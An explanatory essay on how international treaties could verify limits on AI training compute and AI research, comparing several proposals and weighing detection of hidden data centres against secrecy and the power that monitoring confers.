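Even an accurate compute figure can mislead if the developer started from someone else's model, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training. A developer could also train a large model, never release it, and distil it into a smaller one whose own training falls below the threshold. An authority would therefore have to ask about every model that contributed to the final one. It could also test the final model and investigate if it performs much better than expected for its declared compute, though the developer may simply have found a better method.

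### What a treaty would have to check

A government cannot search buildings in another country without that country's consent, so most proposals for international limits on AI include arrangements for checking compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight such proposals, four of which limit training compute. These four are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre; and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025).

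| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | H100s needed to reach the ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 290 |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | No figure | 2,900 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 290,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 290,000 |

The other four focus on verification methods and do not specify the limit. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and *Keep the Future Human* contain no measures for finding chips that a country has not declared.

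*How to Catch a GPU* argues that a treaty would fail first at finding undeclared training. If inspectors can't tell what a known data centre is doing, they can have its power cut off as a last resort. If new chips are escaping, governments can halt production at a handful of factories. There is no comparable last resort for a site that nobody has found. If governments could track new chips perfectly, searching for hidden ones would matter mainly when the treaty began, because the chips already hidden would slowly wear out.

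Treaty drafters therefore have to trade ease of enforcement against coverage. A ban on training above 10^27 FLOP is fairly easy to enforce, since breaking it in 100 days takes about 290,000 chips, but it permits models trained with more compute than most of today's frontier models. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover far more of the dangerous models, but someone could break that ban with a few containers of equipment. On LessWrong, backslashN called the news about Claude's training compute "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and that seems right for agreements with high thresholds.

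Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that fears superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and they chose the low limit deliberately. Under the agreement, which the US and China would lead, any group of more than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach the ban at 10^24, so small unmonitored groups of chips would pose little danger of a large training run. But 16 chips could pass the 10^22 threshold for monitoring in 18 days.

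This plan has serious drawbacks. The limit is below the compute used for open models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP), so nobody could train a new model on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful technology and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets, and that the political will for it does not exist. The case for accepting these drawbacks depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is without the agreement.

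Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes verifying a complete ban on training, by checking that chips only run approved models, from verifying that training stays within agreed limits. Limits are probably harder to verify but let some training continue, and neither method is ready. According to David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let data centres reopen, which would make a pause much cheaper and so easier to agree on.

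### Limits on research

A ban on large training runs would not stop people from finding ways to do more with small ones. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. In a later paper, Scher examined how governments could check that researchers were obeying this restriction. He cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

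Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. Relatively few people can do this research, perhaps tens of thousands, and most would stop if it became a crime. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

Scher lists 28 measures. For known companies, he favours software that reads all their code and alerts inspectors only to possible violations. Inspectors could also review training on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods, which would stop a secret group from testing an idea on a small hidden cluster and then using it on a large declared one. The hardest problem is again the secret data centre, and it would get worse if AI could do the research alone. A secret project would then need chips but few human experts, and would have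 fewer potential informants. He remains unsure how easily countries could verify limits on research.

### Secrecy and the power to watch

The best methods for finding hidden training are also the most intrusive. Software that reads all of a company's code, for example, could expose the company's most valuable techniques to whoever controls the software. Governments also have secrets to protect, so a state may refuse to let foreign inspectors into a military data centre even if it has no forbidden training there. Other states could not tell whether it was protecting secrets or hiding a violation.

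Whoever runs the system also gains power over everyone else. Scher warns that governments could use his measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A registry of chips and researchers could help a government stop a university or an opposition group from using AI. If chips needed regular permission to operate, the country that controlled the permissions could shut down another country's data centres during a trade dispute. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist this. Requiring several governments to agree would spread the power, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

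Some safeguards are available now. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets member states demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No country has ever used that power, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be so embarrassing. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by Chinese and Western researchers, recommends turning broad goals into specific claims that each side can check, and developing the verification tools in ways both sides trust.

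A treaty can be worth having even if some violations go undetected. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on nuclear arms control to argue against planning for the worst case and for doing the technical work before a political opportunity arises. Sixteen hidden chips would break a strict rule but might not change the balance between two countries, whereas 29,000 could.

Countries can also leave out of a treaty whatever they can't agree to inspect. In early 1963, the US and the Soviet Union were divided over a complete ban on nuclear tests only by the number of on-site inspections, with the US wanting seven a year and the Soviet Union offering three (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). That August they agreed to ban tests everywhere except underground, where telling a small explosion from an earthquake might have required inspectors. Underground testing continued for decades. An AI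 treaty that covered only very large training runs would be similarly easy to check, but countries could keep improving their models with smaller ones.
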